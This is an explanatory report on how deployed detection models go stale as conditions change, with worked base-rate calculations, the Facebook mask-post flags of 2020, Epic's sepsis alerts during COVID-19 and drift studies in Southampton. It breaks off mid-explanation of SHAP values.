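# Outdated threat priors in deployed AI models

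## Threat priors and how they go out of date

Hospitals, banks, social networks and chatbot makers use machine learning models to detect dangers such as a patient about to become gravely ill, a stolen card, a violent post or a request for help with a weapon. Engineers train such a model on examples from one period or setting, and the model then applies the patterns it found to cases from another. If conditions have changed, some of those patterns are misleading. A danger may have become rarer, or a former sign of it may have become ordinary, but the model still scores cases as before.

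In early March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks (Crutsinger 2020, *Facebook bans ads for medical face masks amid coronavirus outbreak*). It also removed nearly all posts selling masks on Marketplace, its classified ads section. Both measures were meant to stop people from profiteering on equipment that hospitals lacked. By the start of April, the company's automated systems were sending warnings to volunteers who sewed masks at home and donated them to health workers, including volunteers in Pennsylvania, Illinois and California (Isaac, *Facebook hampers do-it-yourself mask efforts*). One flagged post offered three containers of free spare fabric for pickup from a front yard (WHYY, *Philly volunteers sewing free face masks keep up with demand*). Facebook apologised and said that its systems had "inadvertently blocked some efforts to donate supplies". Some volunteers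 had meanwhile started writing "face coverings" instead of "masks".

Outsiders could not see how the systems distinguished sales from gifts, but the flags probably rested on the assumption that a post offering mask material was likely to come from a profiteer. That assumption was reasonable at the beginning of March but a poor one a month later, when thousands of people were sewing masks.

This report uses *threat prior* as a working label for an assumption of this sort, which a model makes before weighing the case at hand, about how common a danger is and which signs point to it. The term is broader than the statistician's "prior", which covers only how common something is. A *stale prior* is a threat prior that was right for the training data but is wrong for the present use because the model's *operating context* has changed. Operating context means the people, period, tasks and surrounding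 systems involved in an organisation's use of the model. Models that were wrong from the start because somebody trained them on bad examples fall outside the definition of a stale prior.

### A base rate, a link and a rule

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are dangerous. Among posts that mentioned masks, the share from profiteers very likely fell during March 2020 because so many other people started writing about masks. Sew Face Masks Philadelphia, one of the groups that received warnings, gathered almost 4,000 volunteers in about three weeks, according to WHYY.

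A learned link between a sign and a danger can go out of date even when the danger is as common as before. Suppose a model has learned that an offer of goods containing the word "mask" usually comes from a profiteer, and gives the word a heavy weight. Once donors start writing the same way, that weight is too heavy, even if the number of profiteers hasn't changed.

Written rules can also go out of date, even while the model that enforces them works perfectly. Facebook's ban on mask sales was written by people and enforced by automated systems. Had Facebook lifted the ban without changing those systems, every mask sale they correctly detected would have become a false alarm, even though what people posted had not changed. Fraud departments know this problem well. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how investigators who spot a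 new kind of attack write a rule to cover the gap until the model has learned to catch it. Such rules can stop working shortly after they are introduced, and somebody has to withdraw them. An outdated rule can be rewritten, but if a model learned from examples that reviewers labelled under the old rule, rewriting it does not change what the model learned.

### Prior shift, covariate shift and concept drift

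Statisticians describe changes in the data with four probabilities. Let x stand for everything the model receives about a case, such as the words of a post or the amount and hour of a purchase. Let y be 1 if the case is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. P(y) is the base rate, and P(x) is the mix of cases that arrive. P(x|y), "the probability of x given y", describes what dangerous and harmless cases each look like. P(y|x) is the risk for a case with given features, which a detector is built to estimate. The four are related by an identity: P(y|x) × P(x) = P(x|y) × P(y), because both sides equal the probability that a case has both that x and that y.

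*Prior shift*, also called label shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, fraud might become rarer while fraudsters and honest customers each shop as they did before. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reserve the term for problems in which the true class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms.

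*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a shop that starts selling abroad might receive many more large orders at night, even though the risk of such an order hasn't changed. A model that had learned the risk of every kind of order perfectly would not need updating, but real models may misjudge these orders because they were rare in the training data.

*Concept drift* is a change in P(y|x), so that the same order carries a different risk from before. Read literally, this definition also covers every prior shift, because when the base rate falls, so does the risk of every individual case. Here "concept drift" means a change in risk that the new base rate does not fully account for.

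Published papers use these terms differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed half a dozen names for the general problem of training data that differ from later data, and they called such inconsistency "a disservice to the field". Definitions of covariate shift also conflicted, with some requiring P(y|x) to stay fixed and another requiring it to change. They preferred the name "concept shift" for concept drift and judged it the hardest of the common shifts to handle. As of 2012, they considered cases in which P(x) and P(y|x) change together impossible to solve. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, a 2018 Microsoft paper, Mao, Liu and colleagues first define concept drift as any change in the joint distribution of x and y. They then divide it into changes in P(y) and changes in P(x|y), and they note that the two often happen together. A fraudster who finds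 a loophole places many more orders, which raises P(y). An advertising campaign moves honest customers from one product to another, which changes P(x|y=0).

Besides customers and criminals, a company's other models can change the data a fraud model receives. Tax and colleagues describe a shop with one fraud model at login and another at payment. An update to the login model changes which fraudsters get as far as paying, which shifts the payment model's data even though the payment model itself hasn't changed.

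### When the danger becomes rarer

This example uses a detector that catches 90% of threats and flags 5% of harmless cases. It runs on 10,000 cases, first with a base rate of 10% and then with a base rate of 1%. *Positive predictive value*, often called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a harmless case that the detector flags.

| Base rate | Threats | Threats caught | Harmless cases | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
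|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 9,900 | 495 | 15% |

The number of false alarms hardly moves. What has gone is the true catches among which they used to sit, and a reviewer who used to find two real threats in every three alerts now finds about one in six or seven. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites, gives the general formula. With R for the share of threats caught, F for the share of harmless cases flagged and r for the base rate:

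positive predictive value = R × r ÷ (R × r + F × (1 − r))

R and F describe the detector, and a prior shift changes neither. It also doesn't change the AUROC, the most common summary of a detector's quality, which is the chance that a model scores a random dangerous case above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A team that watches only the AUROC would therefore miss a drop in the share of good alerts from two thirds to 15%.

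Computer security researchers met this problem early. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that, on reasonable assumptions about how rare intrusions are, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detection system, and that the rate needed may be unattainably low. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about defences against fraudulent approaches, using a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of benign interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the defence's interventions are against real attacks, but that share falls to 8.3% if only 0.1% of interactions are attacks. To raise it to 47.4%, the defence would have to wrongly interfere with only 0.1% of benign interactions.

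### Correcting for a new base rate

A fall in the base rate also spoils the scores themselves. A score of 0.50 means "as likely dangerous as not", and it means that only in a population like the training data. The remedy is a short calculation in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

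The prior odds are the odds of danger before one looks at the case. If the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, the prior odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so correcting a score for the change multiplies its odds by 1/11. A score of 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 1/11, a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083. The same calculation lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.45 and a score of 0.99 to 0.90.

This adjustment follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a case is dangerous equal the prior odds multiplied by P(x|y=1) ÷ P(x|y=0), which measures how much more often dangerous cases show these features than harmless ones do. The model's score has the old prior odds built in, so they can be divided out and replaced with the new ones without changing the evidence from the features. Elkan proved the result for two classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker gave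 a formula for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), and described it as already well known. It multiplies the score for each class by the ratio of that class's new share of cases to its old share, then rescales the scores to sum to one.

A model's prior can be wrong from the first day of deployment if the base rate in its training data differs from the one where it is used. For example, medical researchers often train a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people because that is an efficient way to study a disease. This builds a base rate of 50% into the model, which is wrong for an ordinary clinic.

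The correction can change what an organisation does. Elkan also derived the score at which acting becomes worthwhile, which depends only on how much harm each possible error does. If a missed threat does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and correct decisions do none, the best policy is to flag every case with a risk of at least 0.10. Under that policy, the organisation would flag the case that scored 0.50 if it used the original score, but not if it used the corrected risk of 0.083.

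Often nobody knows the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it from new cases whose true answers are unknown. The older method works backwards from the share of cases that the detector flags. In the example above, that share falls from 13.5% to 5.85%. The detector flags 90% of threats and 5% of harmless cases, so the new base rate must be (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%. The second method, which Saerens and colleagues propose, starts with the old base rate as its guess. It corrects every score using that guess, averages the corrected scores to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

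They tested both methods on artificial data, using a neural network trained on two classes of equal size. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, their method estimated its share at 14.7% and the older method estimated 18.1%. Correcting with their estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, most of the way to the 94.0% reached with the true share.

All of this assumes, as both papers state, that P(x|y) is unchanged, meaning that dangerous cases and harmless cases each look as they did before. Inputs alone cannot confirm this. Tasche (2023) calls the general problem ill-posed, because different combinations of features and true answers can produce the same inputs. Suppose the detector's flags climb back from 5.85% of cases to 13.5%. The base rate may have returned to 10%, or it may still be 1% while harmless cases have changed so that 12.7% of them are now flagged. If a team assumed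 prior shift in the second situation, it would raise every score by a factor of eleven in odds when the detector was already flagging too many innocent people.

### What the correction cannot repair

Suppose, using invented figures, that the delivery address differs from the billing address in 40% of frauds and 4% of honest purchases. This sign is 40 ÷ 4 = 10 times as common in frauds as in honest purchases, so seeing it multiplies the odds of fraud by 10. With a base rate of 1%, the risk of fraud rises to about 9%.

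Now honest customers change their habits, and 40% of their purchases also show the sign. The multiplier becomes 40 ÷ 40 = 1, so the sign no longer helps distinguish fraud from honest purchases. Out of every 10,000 purchases, 4,000 now show the sign, up from 436, but still only 40 of them are fraudulent. The model still gives each of the 4,000 a 9% chance of fraud, when the true figure is 1%. It also underestimates the risk for purchases without the sign, because the sign's absence used to be weak evidence of honesty. It gives those purchases about a 0.6% chance of fraud, when the true figure is also 1%.

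Prior correction does nothing here because the base rate has not changed, so the ratio of new to old prior odds is 1. Applying a different ratio would not help, because it would multiply all the odds by the same factor and leave the purchases in the same order, which is now wrong. If the model used only this sign, its AUROC would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Moving the threshold would not help either, nor would any other form of *recalibration*, which means adjusting a model's scores or threshold without changing what it has learned about individual signs.

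Only relearning helps, which means showing the model recent purchases labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. This doesn't always require training from scratch. Mao and colleagues give their fraud model running tallies as inputs, such as the recent fraud rate across all purchases, so that its scores can follow the drift without constant retraining. But updating the tallies still depends on somebody finding out which purchases were fraudulent.

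### Why the failure is silent

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" on inputs they were not built for. A model computes a score from the features of the case and the weights fixed in training, without using the date. A purchase that scored 0.92 last year therefore scores 0.92 today, without a crash or any drop in apparent confidence.

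True answers could expose the error, but they arrive late. *Verification delay* is the time between a model's decision and the arrival of the true answer. A merchant may hear of a fraud only weeks or months later, when the cardholder disputes the charge. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives another example: a loan default shows up months after the lending decision.

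If the system blocks a purchase, nobody learns whether the buyer was honest. The resulting data has *selective labels*, meaning that true answers exist only for some cases because the model's own decisions determine which are checked. If a stale prior makes the model block too many honest people, those blocks also remove much of the evidence that the prior is wrong. Treating every blocked purchase as fraud in the next round of training would make matters worse, because the new model would learn the old assumption. A common remedy, which Tax and colleagues note, is to approve a small share of transactions regardless of score and see what happens, although this knowingly lets some fraud through.

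Without true answers, a team can only monitor the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that a change in P(y|x) can't then be detected unless P(x) changes too. In the earlier example, 436 of 10,000 purchases show the sign, and 40 of those are frauds. If the fraudsters drop the habit and 40 more honest purchases start to show the sign, the count stays at 436, but the risk that a purchase with the sign is fraudulent falls from 9% to zero.

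Visible changes are also hard to interpret. Statistical tests can show that a model's inputs have shifted, but only some shifts make a model worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) start from this observation in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) also separates detecting change from detecting harm.

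Leest and colleagues show how easily one can mistake the cause of a change in a model's inputs. They took a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service and estimated its current performance with a standard method that assumes the customers have changed. When users really had become less active, the estimate missed the model's true F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) by only 0.01. They then simulated a database fault that wrote zero activity into half the records, which looked much the same in the inputs. This time the estimate was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had happened.

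Errors are often discovered through the people they hurt. In the case of Facebook's volunteers, group moderators discussed the problem with each other, and reporters took an interest. But a shopper whose card is declined once will probably just shop elsewhere without reporting it.

### Priors that persist and priors that return

Most of the discussion so far concerns a *persisting prior*, one that stayed in force and became wrong as the world changed. A *returning prior* is one that engineers suppressed, perhaps by retraining, filtering the model's output or machine unlearning (methods meant to remove the influence of chosen training data or knowledge), and that later came back.

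A prior that has persisted and one that has returned after a repair look the same to customers. For example, the shop's engineers might notice that the delivery-address sign is worthless and retrain the model until the sign no longer affects the score. Months later, they train the model further for some other purpose, and honest customers with two addresses start to fail the check again, just as they did before the repair. The engineers can tell the difference if they have scored a fixed set of test purchases after every change to the model. If the prior has persisted, those scores stay flat, and the engineers need new data with fresh true answers to show that the scores have become wrong. If it has returned, the scores drop after the repair and later rise again, which raises the question of why the repair did not hold.

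An old danger can also return. Tax and colleagues describe fraudsters who occasionally retry old attacks to check whether the defences still catch them. If engineers have since removed the relevant link because it was stale, the removal becomes a mistake. Engineers who only weakened the link can restore it quickly, but later training might also restore it by accident.

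## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived

In the spring of 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital were struggling with software that warned them about sepsis. It was going off far more often than it had a few weeks earlier, and in April the hospital paused the alerts. The head of the committee responsible later argued in a co-signed letter that the pandemic had made the model outdated. Evidence published since then only partly supports that explanation.

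Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis until after the fact.

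### How the Epic Sepsis Model scores a patient

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that holds the files of about half of all American patients. In 2018 it released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. The model uses what staff have entered in the record to compute a score from 0 to 100 for each hospital patient every 15 or 20 minutes. At Michigan, a score of 6 or more set off an alert. The hospital's operations committee chose that threshold from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

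In the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh described the score as the percent chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. By that description, a patient with a score of 6 has a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that time. A hospital might reasonably accept many false alarms because a missed case can be fatal, but its nurses then have little capacity to handle more.

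The first version is a logistic regression. It multiplies each piece of information by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The records came from three health care organisations, which did not include Michigan. The weights are static, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the model could not adjust to new patients by itself.

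To label the training examples, Epic's engineers identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Singh objected that this trains a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the consequence on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also dropped every score that came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, the usual first steps against suspected sepsis.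 Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspected the data encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

### Why COVID-19 patients might set it off

Epic's training records predate COVID-19, so the model could not have learned about the disease. A feverish, breathless patient in those records might well have had a bacterial infection that was turning into sepsis, while a patient with the same signs in April 2020 quite possibly had COVID-19. If fever and fast breathing raise the model's sepsis score, they would have raised it for both patients.

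Doctors' orders may also have raised the scores. The model's first version includes antibiotics among its inputs, and doctors facing an unfamiliar disease may have prescribed them as a precaution. This is a guess based on what Kamran and colleagues found, but such prescriptions would have raised scores even if the model gave no weight to fever.

Some of these alerts could still have been correct, because sepsis can follow a viral infection as well as a bacterial one, and severe COVID-19 often damages organs. But Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that many hospitals designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis. Antibiotics do nothing against a virus, so a nurse responding to a correct alert might have followed the wrong procedure.

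### The count in 24 hospitals

Wong and colleagues wanted to know whether the Michigan nurses' complaints matched the number of alerts, and whether other hospitals had seen the same thing. They collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from November 2019 to late April 2020. They aligned the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert at every hospital, with at most one alert per patient per day. Dividing the daily alerts by the number of patients therefore gives the share of patients who set one off.

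| Week beginning, in days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients alerting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who triggered alerts had stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first case, so ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain the change. Larger hospitals generally saw a rise, but smaller ones varied more.

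### Sicker patients or a stale prior

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery to make room for COVID-19 patients. Patients having planned operations are usually fairly healthy and rarely set off a sepsis alert, so without them, a larger share of patients set off alerts.

Cancelled operations can explain only part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later count would ever have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The actual share was 21%. Cancelling operations also cannot add 410 alerts a day, so those must have come from patients who scored higher than the usual ones.

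The patients may have scored higher because they were more ill. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave had to move to intensive care or died. They conclude that cancelled surgery and sicker patients can explain the rise in the share. If sepsis had become more common and nothing else had changed, each alert would have been more likely to be correct than before.

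Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what fraction of the alerted patients had sepsis, before and after the first case. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, which they list as a limitation. They found that the software generated many more alerts among fewer patients, which is compatible with both a stale prior and a model that was responding correctly to very ill people.

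Some indirect evidence suggests that accuracy did suffer. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. When a hospital replaces surgical patients with COVID-19 patients, its patient population becomes sicker. Still, a comparison between hospitals can't show what happened inside any one of them in April 2020.

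The model was also weak before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model set off alerts in 18% of them but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported using its own definition of sepsis. Much of the inaccuracy that annoyed the nurses in April 2020 therefore already existed at Michigan before the pandemic, so an outdated prior did not cause it.

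### The committee's account of the shutdown

Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, around when the share in the table passed 20%. Singh said nurses had reported a volume of alerts that "felt untenable".

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) gave a more definite explanation in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They use "dataset shift" to mean a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. They write that the hospital had to deactivate the model because of "spurious alerting", which they attribute to changes in patients' demographic characteristics during the pandemic. They add that the shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis".

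A change in the mix of hospital patients is covariate shift, while a change in what a fever indicates is concept drift. Concept drift is medically plausible here, but the letter contains no figures for either change.

Singh signed both the letter, published in July 2021, and the alert study, published that November. His position gave him direct knowledge of the decision, but it also means the letter's account comes from one of the people who made it. The later paper, which has the data, is more cautious and states only that the increase "could have resulted from dataset shift".

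The hospital did not have to settle this before pausing the alerts, because nurses in an overstretched hospital can respond to only so many, even if they are accurate. Figures from before the pandemic give a rough idea of what the hospital gave up. In about 45 weeks, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or roughly four a week, while setting off alerts in about 150 hospitalisations a week.

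Other hospitals might have had more to lose. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, tested Epic's alerts in its emergency department. When doctors and nurses could see the alerts, patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital than patients who received usual care.

The shutdown was temporary, although Finlayson and colleagues use the word "decommission". The original model was triggering alerts at Michigan again by the time it moved to a newer version in November 2024.

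### A slower kind of ageing

Nurses noticed the change at Michigan because it happened within a month. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when medicine changes gradually. They trained neural networks on intensive care records of patients treated at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010. Four hours after a patient's admission, the networks had to predict whether sepsis would develop within a week. The researchers then tested the same networks on patients from 2017 to 2019. These were research models that no hospital was using.

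Guo and colleagues illustrated the result with 100 hypothetical patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and a rule that flags any patient with a predicted risk above 10%. On patients from the period it was trained on, the model missed 4 of the 11 and falsely flagged 25 of the other 89. On patients from 2017 to 2019, it missed 5 and falsely flagged 32. The share of correct alerts fell from 22% to 16%.

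In total, the old model flagged 38 of the 100 later patients, compared with 32 of the 100 earlier ones. Ward staff would find it very hard to notice an increase of six alerts per hundred patients over most of a decade. Many nurses and doctors would have changed jobs by then, and those who stayed would have had no 2009 alerts to compare with.

A model trained on 2017–2019 patients missed 4 and falsely flagged 23, so the old model was out of date, and sepsis had not simply become harder to predict. Guo and colleagues also tried several training methods meant to find patterns that hold in every period, but these did no better overall than ordinary training on the same years. Predictions of sepsis worsened the most of the four outcomes they studied, and predictions of death worsened much less, so one cannot assume that every medical model becomes outdated at this rate.

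### Who notices and who may switch a model off

Michigan's nurses had someone to complain to, and a committee had the authority to stop the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that all hospitals have such committees. They also want hospitals to make it easy for staff to report problems and to tell them what came of their reports. Their checklist includes temporarily switching the model off in response to sudden events such as a new disease.

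Some changes on the same checklist would never produce a flood of complaints. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a blood test for troponin, a protein that used to show up almost only after a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests come back positive in many other situations, so a model trained on the old test would misinterpret results from the new one. The supplement also cites a change in American billing rules after which recorded cases of severe sepsis nearly tripled, practically overnight, which is a problem for any model that learned to identify sepsis from billing codes.

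For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 specialists about who watches for such changes. Nearly all knew that models get worse with time, but none described a well-resourced programme for checking. One senior informatics officer recalled that five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that the first remedy was a yearly check. Another interviewee had worked in a hospital where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense.

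The interviewees also disagreed about whose job this should be. A machine learning researcher thought researchers weren't responsible for making sure deployment goes well, and considered hospital IT teams too burdened with old software to take it on. A legal expert doubted that doctors could serve as the safeguard, and compared the idea to leaving only the goalkeeper on a football pitch. Nurses may each see one odd result for a certain kind of patient, months apart, without anyone connecting the cases. Owens and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum".

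They go further and argue that hospitals have an interest in not knowing, since it is harder to hold an institution liable for a harm it never discovered. The interviews support this less well. The interviewees knew about the problem and put other things first, but the reason could as easily be a shortage of money and staff as a wish to avoid blame. The sample is also small, and everyone in it did some academic research, so hospitals without research departments may well do less.

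One interviewee suggested applying the rules for hospital laboratories to AI. American laboratories must name a director responsible for the quality of testing and must check each test locally, even after a regulator has approved it. A similar rule would at least make clear whom a nurse should call. Automatic monitoring could help detect the slow changes that nurses can't see, and hospitals in Southampton and Toronto have supplied data for testing it.

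### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. It uses many decision trees instead of the single weighted sum, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

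| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.7% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 2.2% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The new version was better at every site. It also depends much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures were counted, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. But most of its alerts are still false, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

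The alerts themselves could have affected these figures, because the researchers' definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

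Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the second version for more than five months at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing anyone the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the same definition. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model again performed worse on very ill people, with an AUROC of 0.74 among the emergency patients whom staff had classed as needing immediate attention.

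Local training fits the model to each hospital's own recent patients, which should remove some of the mismatch that Michigan had from the start, but it doesn't account for later changes. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on patients from the first five months of 2023, so the training data would include no cases of a disease that appeared afterward, just as the first version's data included no cases of COVID-19. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline during their test, but it lasted less than six months and included no disruption comparable to the pandemic.

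*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that first checks whether a patient resembles those in its training data. If not, it labels the case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. This could prevent many false alarms from an unfamiliar disease, but the patients labeled indeterminate would get no sepsis warning.

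Competing products are also arriving. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared a sepsis detector from Bayesian Health, a company with roots at Johns Hopkins University. But hospitals have been slow to replace Epic's old model. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first.

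## Detecting the change in hospital data: Southampton and Toronto

Nobody at Michigan measured whether the sepsis alerts had become less accurate, so the hospital had little evidence beyond the nurses' complaints. Researchers in Southampton and Toronto later used records from the same months to test whether software could have detected the change. Both teams ran simulations in which they trained a model on patients from before the pandemic and ran it on later patients whose outcomes they already knew, so no doctor acted on the predictions.

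### A triage model in Southampton

Emergency department staff triage arriving patients, sorting them so that doctors see the most urgent cases first. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict at triage whether the hospital would admit a patient or send them home. The prediction is a rough danger signal, since hospitals mostly admit people who are seriously ill or frail. It could also help staff find beds in advance. The model combines many small decision trees, and its inputs include age, the reason for the visit, how the patient arrived, vital signs such as breathing rate, and conditions recorded at earlier visits.

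The data covered 82,402 adult attendances at Southampton General Hospital from April 2019 to April 2020. The researchers trained the model on the first 40,309. They tested it on the next 37,367, up to the start of Britain's lockdown on 23 March, and separately on the 4,726 that followed. The AUROC was 0.856 before the lockdown and 0.826 after it. The margins of error don't overlap, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but 0.03 is small for such an upheaval.

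A weekly check of the AUROC would have given little warning. It stayed within its normal range in the first weeks of March, although the patients had already started to change. Fewer people were walking in, and fewer had wounds or head injuries. Those who came were older and more likely to need admission. The weekly figures also became less precise during the lockdown, because the hospital saw about 850 of these patients a week, down from about 1,500.

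Judging by the number of attendances, the training data ended around early October, but the model's accuracy held steady through its first winter, until the pandemic.

### Why average precision went up

Duckworth and colleagues also calculated the model's average precision, which is its positive predictive value averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Average precision rose during the pandemic, even though the model had become worse at telling patients who would be admitted from those who would go home.

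The higher admission rate explains the contradiction. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital admits 400 of every 1,000 patients. The model flags 300 of them, along with 120 of the 600 who go home, so 71% of its flags are correct. Then the hospital starts admitting 600 of every 1,000. The model flags 450 of these and 100 of the 400 who go home. Now 82% of its flags are correct, but it wrongly flags 25% of the patients who go home, up from 20%. The share of correct flags rises only because there are fewer discharged patients to flag by mistake. Even random guessing would have a higher average precision after the change, since its average precision equals the admission rate.

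Duckworth and colleagues compared the two periods with the model set to catch 75% of admissions in each, and again found more false alarms among discharged patients. They conclude that the deterioration affected only those patients. But fixing the share of admissions caught guarantees this result, because the share missed cannot rise. A hospital that had kept its old threshold might have seen a different mix of errors.

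### Tracking what drives each prediction

The Southampton team used SHAP values to find out what had changed about the patients, since accuracy figures don't show this. SHAP values divide a prediction among the model's inputs. They are based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a payment among players who had earned it together.

A hypothetical model uses only breathing rate and means of arrival, and predicts a 30% risk of admission for the average patient. One patient is breathing fast and came by ambulance. The model would estimate her risk at 50% given only her breathing, 45% given only the ambulance, and 75% given both. Fast breathing therefore adds 20 points if counted first and 30 if counted after the ambulance. Its SHAP value is the average, 25. The ambulance adds 15 or 25 points, depending on the order, so its SHAP value is 20. The two values add up to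 the 45 points between her predicted risk and the average patient's. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order of adding them.

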